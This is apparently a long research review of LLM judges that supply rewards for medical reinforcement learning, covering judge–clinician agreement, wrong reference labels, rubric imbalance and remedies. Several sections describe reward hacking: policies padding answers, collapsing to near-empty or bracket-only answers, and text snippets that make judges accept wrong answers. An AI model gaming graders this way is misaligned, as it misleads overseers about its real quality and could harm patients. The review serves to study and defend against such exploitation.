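If two clinicians each mislabel 10% of the answers on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with each other on 82% of the answers (0.9² + 0.1²). A perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%. A judge that made as many mistakes as they do, also independently, would agree with each on 82%, so a rate that looks mediocre would mean that the judge was as accurate as a clinician.

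A majority vote gives a better standard. The majority of three such clinicians would be wrong on 2.8% of the answers, so a perfect judge could agree with it on about 97%. These figures hold only if the clinicians' mistakes are independent. Doctors who learned from the same outdated guideline will make the same mistake, and a judge that also learned from it will agree with their wrong answer.

The choice of reference can greatly change the measured agreement. In one study that Li and colleagues describe, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first figure overstates the judge's reliability. On a yes-or-no question, any verdict matches at least one expert whenever the experts disagree, so the judge's score rises as the experts disagree more often.

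Clinicians may also disagree because one grades strictly and another leniently, as in the leishmaniasis example. Clearer instructions can remove that kind of disagreement, but not the kind that comes from uncertainty about the patient. If clinicians still disagree about an answer after discussing it, the judge isn't clearly wrong whichever verdict it gives, and researchers should report such answers separately.

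### Three checks of judges used in training

Three projects that trained medical models also checked the judges that supplied their rewards.

| Model | Judge | Sample | Result | Had the policy trained with this judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | GPT-4o | About 200 verdicts from the reinforcement learning stage | 94.5% accurate | Apparently |
| Med-R³ | DeepSeek-V3 | 30 answers from each of several datasets | 97% to 100% accurate on five datasets | Probably |
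| HuatuoGPT-3 | Trained 8B judge | 200 verdicts on single criteria | Kappa 0.62 | Yes |
| HuatuoGPT-3 | GPT-4.1 | The same 200 | Kappa 0.72 | No, but the 8B judge had learned from GPT-4.1 |

Chen and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's verdicts by hand but don't say whether a clinician took part. This matters little for their comparison with exact matching, because many of exact matching's mistakes probably came from differences in wording that an attentive reader could recognise without medical training.

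GPT-4o's own accuracy is harder to interpret. It misjudged 11 of 200 answers, so its true accuracy could plausibly be between 90% and 97%. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the answers were correct, or whether the mistakes were false positives or false negatives. If 120 of the answers were correct, the 11 mistakes could mean a false negative rate of 9% and no false positives, or a false positive rate of 14% and no false negatives.

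The questions were also easier to grade than medical questions in general, because Chen and colleagues had removed those whose answers might not be unique. Lu and colleagues did the same for Med-R³. This filtering is sensible for training, but it removes many of the questions on which a judge and a clinician would be most likely to disagree.

GPT-4o was slightly more accurate in the first stage, at 96.5%, when it graded its own answers instead of the policy's. The difference is only about four verdicts and could easily be chance, so it is not evidence that the judge became less reliable as the policy trained with it. However, the sample may include verdicts from early in the run, before the policy had learned much.

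Lu and colleagues report the highest agreement. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to questions from five exam and rare-disease datasets, DeepSeek-V3 graded 148 of 150 correctly, compared with 87 for exact matching. The gap was widest on the two versions of RareArena, a collection of rare-disease cases, where the judge graded 59 of 60 answers correctly and exact matching only 20. Rare diseases often have long names with many variants, which may be why exact matching did poorly.

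The judge was right on all 30 answers in three of the five datasets, but a judge with a 5% error rate would get 30 out of 30 about a fifth of the time. The full set of 150 answers is better evidence, and suggests an overall error rate below about 5%.

The sampled answers probably came from a trained policy. In the version of RareArena where the case description runs up to the final diagnosis, exact matching misjudged 21 of the 30 answers. If it errs only by rejecting correct answers, at least 21 of them (70%) were correct. Qwen2.5-7B got about 32% of these cases right before training and 63% after it.

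By the same reasoning, the sample contained at most nine wrong answers, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right at least 70% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did much better than that, but the result mainly shows that it recognises correct answers under unfamiliar names. Nine wrong answers are too few to show how reliably it detects wrong answers.

HuatuoGPT-3's check is the most relevant to training, although its agreement figures are the lowest. The doctor labelled outputs from a policy that had already been trained with the 8B judge. For each of 200 items, the doctor decided whether one answer met one criterion. The paper compared those labels with the verdicts of the 8B judge and of GPT-4.1, whose verdicts had been used to train the 8B judge.

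Besides kappa, Chen, Xie and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81 for the 8B judge and 0.85 for GPT-4.1. If F1 refers to the criteria met, and the judges and the doctor marked about the same number of criteria as met, these scores and the kappas are consistent with a sample in which answers met about half of the criteria. The 8B judge would then have disagreed with the doctor on about 19% of the items, and GPT-4.1 on about 14%. With such an even split, a judge couldn't have scored well by giving the same verdict every time.

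If a rubric has eight criteria and errors are independent, the 8B judge, with an error rate of 19% per criterion, would agree with the doctor on every criterion for only 19% of answers. GPT-4.1 would do so for 30%. The total score is affected less, since one wrong mark out of eight changes it only a little unless that criterion carries many points.

These kappas don't show that the two judges are worse than GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 in the other checks, because deciding whether a letter justifies the choice of a graft is harder than matching two names for a disease. Only one doctor labelled the answers, so it is also impossible to say how much of the disagreement came from the judges' errors. Nobody labelled answers from before training, so we can't tell whether the 8B judge had become less reliable as the policy adapted to it.

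### HealthBench's grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests models on 5,000 healthcare conversations with more than 48,000 physician-written criteria. Its official grader is GPT-4.1, so the doctor's check in *HuatuoGPT-3* is also evidence about HealthBench, though only indirect, because GPT-5 Chat wrote the criteria in that check. If the result carries over, GPT-4.1 and a doctor would disagree on roughly one HealthBench criterion in seven. Random mistakes would nearly cancel out over thousands of conversations, but a general tendency towards leniency or strictness would skew the scores.

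Chen, Xie and colleagues had three graders score the same HealthBench responses from Qwen3-8B and from a policy that they had trained from that model's base version:

| Grader | Qwen3-8B | Trained policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B judge | 48.5 | 70.7 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (official) | 45.9 | 67.2 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 41.8 | 65.1 | 23.3 |

The choice of grader changes a model's score by up to seven points, so HealthBench scores are comparable only if the same grader produced them. The difference between the two models, however, hardly depends on the grader. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the 8B judge's weaknesses, the improvement should have been much smaller under the other two graders.

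The three models may still share weaknesses, because the 8B judge learned from GPT-4.1 and OpenAI made both of the larger graders. Lu and colleagues compared less closely related models by replacing DeepSeek-V3 with LLaMA3.1-70B-Instruct as the final evaluator. The average score of their trained Qwen2.5-7B fell from 56.0% to 55.1%. This small drop suggests that the choice of evaluator had little effect on the score, but neither comparison involved a clinician.

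In 2026, OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which has 525 physician-written tasks based on clinicians' work. The grader is now GPT-5.4, and a response loses about 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. Long answers tend to meet more criteria because they include more information, even if the grader marks every criterion perfectly. The length penalty addresses this weakness of rubrics, but doctors would still have to establish whether GPT-5.4 applies the rubrics correctly.

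### What healthcare studies measure and omit

The review by Li and colleagues covers 134 studies published up to February 2026. The field is very young, with only seven of the studies dating from 2024 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. GPT-4o was the most common judge, used in 34 studies, which means many of the results are already dated.

The studies measured agreement in different ways, and the review gives ranges for the three most common:

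| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

(The review's discussion gives 0.93 as the highest kappa, which doesn't match its results.) These figures cover at most 36 of the 134 studies, or about a quarter, and fewer if any study appears twice. They may also overstate agreement, because researchers whose judge agreed poorly with experts have less reason to publish.

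The highest agreement rate, 96%, came from a panel of four judges that scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Experts reviewed 500 samples, so sampling error isn't a serious concern. But the task was narrow, and the figure means little without knowing what share of the questions the experts approved. If they approved 96%, a judge that approved every question would also have agreed with them 96% of the time.

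Another study reported an agreement rate of 80% and a kappa of only 0.59. Li and colleagues infer from the gap that one category dominated the ratings. But if there were only two categories, an even split between them would produce almost the same kappa, 0.60. If both the judge and the experts had put 90% of the items in one category, 80% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

Judges agreed with experts most closely on well-defined tasks. When judges checked 13,290 individual statements from hospital summaries against patient records, agreement was 89%. It was 73% for responses in mental health counselling, where experts rate qualities that are harder to define. Comparing a diagnosis with a reference is more like checking statements against records, so there is some reason for optimism about yes-or-no judges in medicine.

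The review also documents mistakes that an average can hide. One judge that graded medical students' practice consultations was lenient until researchers told it to mark more strictly. Judges that assessed predicted diagnosis codes confused long-standing conditions with new ones, which made the predictions look better than they were. In some tests on clinical summaries, judges tracked the experts' ratings less closely than an older program that measures text similarity did.

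According to Li and colleagues, many studies report little about cost or reproducibility, and some describe their prompts, samples or expert labels incompletely. Most of the evidence comes from archived cases and benchmarks rather than clinics. Of the 54 studies on clinical decisions, 19 focused on diagnosis and screening, eight on treatment, and only five on safety and quality. Harmful advice after a correct diagnosis therefore falls into one of the least-studied areas.

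Li and colleagues stress that letting unsafe output pass is the most dangerous mistake, which in a reward judge would be a false positive. None of the three measures in the table shows how often that happens.

The review examines judges as evaluators rather than as sources of reward, so its figures mostly describe answers that no policy had adapted to the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but at only 0.24 when researchers had altered them. This suggests that agreement could also fall substantially when a policy alters its answers during training.

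## What grading errors do to medical training

A policy trained on medical tasks can get the wrong reward even when its judge makes no mistakes. The reference answer may be wrong, or the grading criteria may leave out something that matters to the patient.

*Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) mentions a calculation that can illustrate three kinds of grading error. Doctors convert opioid doses into the amount of morphine with the same effect. For 100 mg of methadone a day, older US guidance gives 1,200 mg of morphine and current guidance gives 470 mg. If the reference answer is 1,200, a policy that answers 470 earns no reward, however carefully the judge compares the two numbers. If the reference is 470, the judge could still misread a correct answer. And if the criteria cover only the number, an answer that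 gives 470 and then tells the patient to stop the drug overnight earns full reward.

### Wrong reference answers

The methadone question comes from MedCalc-Bench, a set of about 11,100 patient notes, each paired with a medical score or dose to calculate. Its creators had GPT-4 extract the relevant facts from each note and wrote programs for the 55 formulas. Ye and colleagues found mistakes in both steps. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin, and one program added a component of a coma score twice. Other questions, such as one that applied a human fluid formula to a 1.1 kg cat, had no valid answer.

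To estimate how common such mistakes were, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each question from scratch five times, with web search and a code interpreter, and kept an answer if at least four attempts agreed. This gave new labels for 887 of the 1,047 test questions. Of these, 220 differed from the original label by more than 5%, and another 66 marked the question as unanswerable, so about 32% of the original labels for these questions were probably wrong. For comparison, Gupta and Joshi report wrong references for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known coding test.

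Three physicians checked only a small part of this by calculating the answers to 50 questions on which the old and new labels strongly disagreed, without seeing either label. The new labels matched the physicians' answers 37 times and the old ones 10 times. This is good evidence that Gemini was usually right in large disagreements, but not that it was right in small ones. Only one physician answered each question, and another might have calculated a different score where a note covers weeks of illness without specifying which date to use.

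Ye and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B twice with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions in the same order, changing only the labels used as reference answers. A program gave most of the reward for a number within 5% of the reference, so no judge's mistakes could affect the result. When tested against the new labels, the policy trained on the new labels scored 71.4% and the policy trained on the old labels scored 62.6%, a difference of 8.7 points before rounding. There was a clear gap in all nine combinations of learning rate and drift penalty they tried.

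Part of the gap may have little to do with calculating scores correctly. In 66 of the 887 test questions, or 7.4%, the right response is that no score can be calculated. The old labels always gave a value, so the policy trained on them never earned the correctness reward for declining to answer. If one policy got all 66 right and the other none, those questions would account for 7.4 of the 8.7 points. Their real contribution must be smaller, but it can't be determined from the overall accuracies. The policy trained on the new labels could also learn Gemini's conventions, such as which date to use in a long case history, and the test rewarded the same conventions.

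If none of the policy's eight answers matches a wrong reference, the policy learns almost nothing about the calculation from that question. It learns the reference's mistake only if it sometimes makes that mistake itself. This may explain why so many wrong labels lowered the score by only about nine points. A faulty formula is more dangerous than an isolated slip because the policy is rewarded for the same mistake on every question that uses the formula.

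### Wrong verdicts

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) kept the questions and criteria fixed and changed the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. One run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but did not affect training.

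On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 17.1% of the medical criteria. False positives made up 10.3% of all its verdicts and false negatives 6.8%. Mahmoud and colleagues call these figures rates, but a false positive rate is the share of unmet criteria that a judge marks as met, and a false negative rate is the share of met criteria that it marks as unmet. The panel's grading of other prompts suggests that the untrained policy met about 29% of the criteria. If so, the weak judge's false positive rate was about 15% and its false negative rate about 23%, while the strong judge's were about 7% and 11%.

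Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of new medical credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise with the weak judge, so the rise was not limited to a small model.

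The 65% is the share of new credits that were wrong, not the share of all credits. Mistakes are overrepresented among new credits because a verdict that changes by chance also counts as one. The share would also rise if the policy ran out of real improvements. The scores are clearer evidence of exploitation, because the weak judge's reward kept rising while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36.

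Even so, training with the weak judge improved the policy overall. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. With the strong judge, the policy reached 31.6. At step 450, the weak judge had produced about 60% of the strong judge's gain, and stopping around step 200 would have preserved more of it.

Judges wrongly gave credit to three kinds of answer, in similar numbers. For example, one criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge might accept an answer that states only half of this, one that only implies it, or one that discusses blood in pregnancy without making the point. The prompt told the judges to accept a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, but this was evidently not enough. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes,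 in almost the same proportions.

These findings depend on the panel, which may not grade as a doctor would. On a separate set of answers labeled by medical experts, the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on a measure of agreement with the experts. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did as well as the panel's members, scoring 80.2, and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, was not much worse at 76.3. Doctors might have accepted some of the credits that the panel rejected.

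Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide, without a panel, when to stop training. The policy answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program then measures how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, but the judge's own reward showed no corresponding change.

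### Criteria that leave out what matters

The strong judge solved most of the problem with verdicts, yet its policy may still have become worse at answering questions. On 500 medical prompts, the panel compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the *untrained* model on 78.4%. (The paper's counts, which leave out ties, work out at 86% and 82%.) The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

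| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain the pattern fairly well. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training, the policy met 43% of the first kind of criteria, up from 28%, and 50% of the second, down from 52%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. It met 60% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, up from 26%, but its safety rating fell slightly.

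The fall in factual correctness seems to come mostly from length. When the policy met more of the content criteria, its answers tended to make many more claims, including more incorrect ones, but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed. The additional errors still matter because a patient could act on any of them.

However, the judges without the rubric were also given criteria. Their instructions said that a long list with several errors should score below a short, accurate answer, which roughly describes what training had changed. No doctor compared the answers. The result was less one-sided on HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding mistakes. There, the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model in 57% of the comparisons that had a winner.

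The size of the decline is uncertain, but a judge can't penalise padding or false statements if no criterion covers them. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train another policy with rebalanced rubrics, so they have shown that the imbalance and the decline occur together, but not that the imbalance causes the decline.

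*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse (2026)* points out that when a weighted sum combines the criteria, a policy can make up for missing a critical item by meeting easier ones. Suppose a rubric for chest pain gives two points for advising emergency care and one each for mentioning diet, exercise and follow-up. An answer that omits the emergency advice can score three out of five, while one that gives only that advice scores two.

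### Several verdicts instead of one

Three medical projects from 2026 tried to make the reward more informative than a single yes or no. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changed both the criteria and the scoring. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for a question, and a fourth model kept only those that all three had proposed in some form. Every rubric also included two general criteria, factual correctness and appropriateness.

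The judge, Qwen3-32B, marked each criterion as correct, missing or wrong, for a score of +1, 0 or −1. The reward was the average of these scores, minus a penalty for excessive length. Suppose one answer gets two of three points right and the third wrong, and another gets one right and doesn't mention the others. Yes-or-no scoring gives them 0.67 and 0.33, so it favors the answer with the error. Three-state scoring gives both 0.33. Correct points can still outweigh an error, since an answer with nine correct points and one dangerous mistake scores 0.8.

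If all eight answers to a question had the same reward, the judge compared them in pairs. It judged each pair in both orders, and the winner got an advantage of +1 and the loser −1 only if the two verdicts agreed. Zhu and colleagues added these parts one at a time to the training of a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 87.3 |
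| Criteria from one model | 23.6 to 26.0 | 80.6 to 82.8 |
| Criteria that three models agreed on | 32.7 | 45.3 |
| With correct, missing and wrong | 36.4 | 44.4 |
| With comparisons for ties | 39.0 | 74.7 |

The gains on HealthBench-Hard are large, but it also uses rubrics. On the five medical tests with fixed answers, the average rose only from 53.9 to 54.3. The policy apparently learned much more about what a good answer should cover than about medicine.

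The method seems unlikely to explain the result in the last column. The comparisons supplied an advantage for only 90 of roughly 15,500 groups, yet the score for instruction following rose by 30 points. Each version had a single training run, and chance differences between runs seem a more likely explanation. If so, chance could also explain part of the smaller changes on HealthBench-Hard.

Zhu and colleagues also had two medical experts rate criteria for 17 questions. The experts found 99% of the criteria that the models agreed on clinically relevant, compared with 86% to 87% of those from a single model. But nobody checked the judge's comparisons against clinicians' preferences. Requiring agreement also removes any criterion that only one model proposed, while leaving in any mistake that all three share.

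*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) combines yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion into a continuous reward with partial credit. Meeting 17 of 18 criteria earns nearly full credit instead of nothing, and one version adds a bonus that grows with the length of the rubric. On 500 heart-related examples from HealthBench, the version with the bonus raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.2% to 50.2%. Training with standard rubric rewards brought accuracy to 39.6% with a weighted sum and 41.2% with a single overall score.

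It is unclear why the new reward did so much better. The weighted sum also gives partial credit, so partial credit alone can't explain the difference. The paper's explanation is that the bonus strengthens the signal from long rubrics. But all the answers in a GRPO group share one rubric, so normalization would cancel a bonus that only shifts or rescales their rewards. The gain over the original model also includes the effect of an earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning, which the main comparison doesn't report separately.

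One clinician reviewed 56 of the trained policy's answers, found 61% acceptable and rated only one as unsafe, but judged that 14% could cause serious or life-threatening harm if a patient acted on them without further advice. Only one answer contained a factual error. The more common faults were failing to ask for relevant information, missing the need for emergency care and giving false reassurance, so a judge that only checked facts would have missed nearly all of them. The clinician did not review the original model's answers, so we can't tell whether training made these faults more or less common.

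Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026), in *MedUPS*, trained policies to predict the next step in unusual cases, such as which test to order. They used published case reports, and the reference was whatever happened next. A DeepSeek model gave each answer 0 to 2 points on four criteria:

reward = (3 × correct + specific + 2 × grounded + complete) / 14

"Grounded" means that the answer relies only on facts from the case so far. The weights favor correctness, but a wrong step can still outscore a partly correct one. A wrong step that is specific and well grounded can earn 6/14 (0.43), while a partly correct step that is vague and includes some unsupported details can earn 5/14 (0.36).

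Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 55.2% to 66.7%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same examples reached 59.6%. For HuatuoGPT-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning did better, with 50.0% against 44.4% for reinforcement learning. Ben Shoham and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps most when the policy is already good enough for its answers to differ in informative ways.

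A DeepSeek model also supplied these scores. The best policy's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 58.0% when GPT-5.6 graded its answers instead. The researchers did not regrade the untrained model, so the improvement under a different judge is unknown. They had no labels from clinicians and did not test other weights. They also did not train with a single yes-or-no verdict, so the result doesn't show that four criteria work better than one.

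Some of the remaining errors come from the references. In one case, the policy recommended an MRI for a painless lump near the knee. The doctors in the report had started with an X-ray and an ultrasound and did the MRI later, so the judge marked the answer incorrect. A language model then classified the best policy's failures. On questions about what to do next, it attributed about three quarters of the failures to this kind of disagreement and none to clinical error, though it had been instructed to avoid calling a failure clinical in doubtful cases. If the training references have the same problem, the reward discourages reasonable decisions that differ from the one a particular doctor made.

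### Penalties for known tricks

Developers can also penalize a policy for using tricks they have already seen. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models (2026)* describes two such tricks. Policies added rare diseases to every case, and the judge favored vague diagnoses that fit many diseases. The researchers added a penalty for diagnoses that contradict the case or basic medical knowledge. They also penalized diagnoses that match most of the diseases the original doctors had considered and ruled out, because these are too vague to be useful. For example, if the reference diagnosis is bacterial meningitis, "infection of the nervous system" also matches viral meningitis and encephalitis.

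Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, wanted to stop policies from skipping the reasoning. Their questions were multiple-choice, so they needed no judge. The policy had to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. The reward was

reward = correctness − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The early-answer penalty applied if the text in the reasoning section was too similar to phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the structure penalty applied if the policy wrote too much before that section.

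Qwen2.5-3B broke the rules in 5% of its answers after training with the penalties, compared with 23% after training without them, and its accuracy rose from 34% to 40%. Llama-3.2-3B also broke the rules less often on familiar questions. On questions from another test, however, its violations rose from 32% to 36% and its accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because there were 1,000 training questions and 200 questions in each test.

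The penalties may also have taught the model less about reasoning than intended. In a separate breakdown, nearly all the violations were text in the wrong place, which occurred in 13% of answers without the penalties and 2% with them. Early answers made up 1% at most, so that penalty had almost nothing to correct. Tarek and Beheshti counted violations with the same detector they used in the reward. That detector would miss a policy that had learned to skip the reasoning in different words.

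## Ways to make the reward more reliable

Some remedies penalise known tricks and leave the judge unchanged. Others replace the judge, add a second grader, change the judge's input or use no judge. Researchers have tested most of these remedies against only one kind of error. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found only seven that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Many other results come from offline tests, which measure a judge's verdicts on a fixed set of answers without training a policy.

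### Judges trained to reject empty answers

After their policy collapsed into near-empty answers, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject such answers. They started from the 160,000 graded answers that Su and colleagues had used to train their 7B judge. For a random 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution and kept only the first sentence. In a typical one, it wrote that solving the problem requires finding two sets and their intersection. They labelled all of these sentences incorrect, added them to the original examples and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data.

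The ten near-empty answers in the test did not appear in the training data:

| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one answer on one test set | Kappa with human graders | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, not fine-tuned | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 | 78.3% |
| Su and colleagues' 7B judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| Hardened 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |
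| Hardened 32B judge | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 86.8% |

The extra examples did not make the judge noticeably worse at grading ordinary answers. They account only for the fall from 1.1% to 0.1%, since Su and colleagues' judge already rejected nearly all the near-empty answers. The fall in the highest rate matters more, because a policy can exploit the judge with a single answer that it wrongly accepts. An answer that the judge accepts 2.9% of the time would score above its group's average only on questions where almost nothing else earns a reward.

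The method requires few resources, but Zhao and colleagues tested it only offline. It also addresses only answers without content. A judge that has learned to reject opening sentences may still accept a confident claim that the answer is correct.

Gupta and Joshi describe a test of a similar idea in reinforcement learning, from the study in which five of ten runs collapsed on competition mathematics. The researchers searched for short pieces of text that made their judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuned judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. But another search found new pieces of text that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The policy didn't find these during training, though a longer run or a stronger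 policy might. The study tested only one combination of policy and judge.

### A more accurate judge may add little

The small judge xVerify is far more accurate offline than Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker. But Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points more than using Math-Verify.

One likely reason is that a policy adapts to a rule. Gupta and Joshi note that policies learned to put their answers in the marked box that Math-Verify looks for. As a policy does this more often, the rule rejects fewer correct answers, so the better judge has fewer errors to fix. An offline test doesn't show this because it uses answers from models that were never trained to satisfy the rule. A medical policy would have more difficulty adapting because it can't predict which of several names for a disease the reference will use.

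The stronger argument for xVerify is that policies have failed to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues tested its 0.5-billion-parameter version on their 14 kinds of worthless answer, and it accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of the problems. None of their six training runs with this judge ended in exploitation, although they had taught the policies to write worthless answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the policy trained with the 3B version scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 20.4% for the best of the other policies trained on the same questions. That difference is less than half a problem, so the benefit of xVerify is that it avoids a collapse, not that it raises the score.

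### A rule first, then a judge

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, so a developer can keep the answers a checker accepts and send only those it rejects to a judge. This is meant to catch correct answers that the checker wrongly rejected, and it uses less compute than judging every answer.

*TinyV* shows how much training signal those false negatives can remove. In one comparison from early in training, the rule marked every answer wrong for 50% of the questions, while two larger models did so for 35%. For the other 15%, the policy had solved the question at least once, but every answer got a reward of 0, so GRPO could not learn from those questions. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on 159,000 examples labelled by larger models and ran it on the answers the rule rejected, which added 6% to the training time.

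| Policy | Grader | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rule | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rule, then judge | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule, then judge | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |

On average, the judge added 2.6 points for the first policy and 2.8 for the second. Most of this gain comes from HardVerify-Math, 250 questions that the researchers selected because their answers are hard for rules to grade. On the other three tests, the average gains are only 0.2 and 1.6 points. These may be underestimates, because a rule graded those tests and may have rejected correct answers in formats that only the judge had rewarded. But the researchers also chose training questions on which the rule made mistakes, so a developer with a more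 ordinary set of questions should expect a smaller gain.

The combination in *From Accuracy to Robustness* worked in the same way. It added 2.3 points in mathematics and increased training time by 25.7%, probably mostly because the judge wrote out its reasoning. A second experiment, on questions from science and other fields, used *General-Reasoner*'s 1.5B judge. The policy scored 45.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 41.4% with the rule alone. The difference is only about seven of the test's 198 questions. Training with the same judge had made Aggarwal and colleagues' policy worse than no training. In this experiment, however, the judge graded only the answers that the rule rejected, and the questions came from the project that had produced the judge.

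The policy trained with the researchers' own fine-tuned judge scored 35.9%, slightly below its 36.4% before training. The rule did not protect against exploitation, because a worthless answer always fails the rule and so reaches the judge.

Adding a judge can also make random errors worse. If the rule never accepts a wrong answer, the combination has a higher Youden's index than the rule alone only when

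judge's FPR < rule's FNR × share of the rule's false negatives that the judge accepts

Cai and colleagues measured a rule that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and a judge that accepted 83.8% of correct answers and 33.6% of wrong ones. Suppose the judge rechecked the answers the rule rejected and still accepted 83.8% of the correct ones. This would raise Youden's index only if the judge's false positive rate were below 8.7%. At 33.6%, it would lower the index from 0.90 to 0.65.

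The condition is easier to meet in medicine, where exact matching rejects many more correct answers. If a rule rejected half of the correct answers, the same judge would help as long as its false positive rate was below 42%. *TinyV*'s judge can't be checked against this condition because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, the paper doesn't report the judge's false positive rate.

### Hiding the question

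If the prompt leaves out the question, a judge can't solve it and grade against its own solution. Zhao and colleagues measured the average share of near-empty answers that two judges accepted with and without the question:

| Questions | 72B, with question | 72B, without | 7B, with question | 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
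| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Exams in many subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| General reasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

Hiding the question from the judge adds no expense, and Zhao and colleagues recommend it for mathematics. They warn that judges often need the question in other subjects. In medicine, hiding it could therefore reduce one kind of false positive but add other errors.

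Hiding the question also doesn't work for every judge. Lyu and colleagues hid it from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which still accepted a single bracket as the answer to 85% of the problems. They also hid it from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the easiest judge to exploit in their study.

However, the earlier finding that policies exploited a fine-tuned judge more often than the general-purpose model it came from may not be due to fine-tuning alone. Both in Lyu and colleagues' runs and in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, only the fine-tuned judge received the question. A pair of training runs that differed only in whether the judge received the question would show whether including it makes a judge easier to exploit.

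### More reasoning and repeated votes

Letting a judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts does not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues tested the two changes together offline and found that the effect depended on the judge and the subject. On exams in many subjects, the share of near-empty answers that the 72B judge accepted fell from 51% to 5%. On school mathematics, that share rose from 88% to 96% for the 72B judge and from 13% to 88% for the 7B judge.

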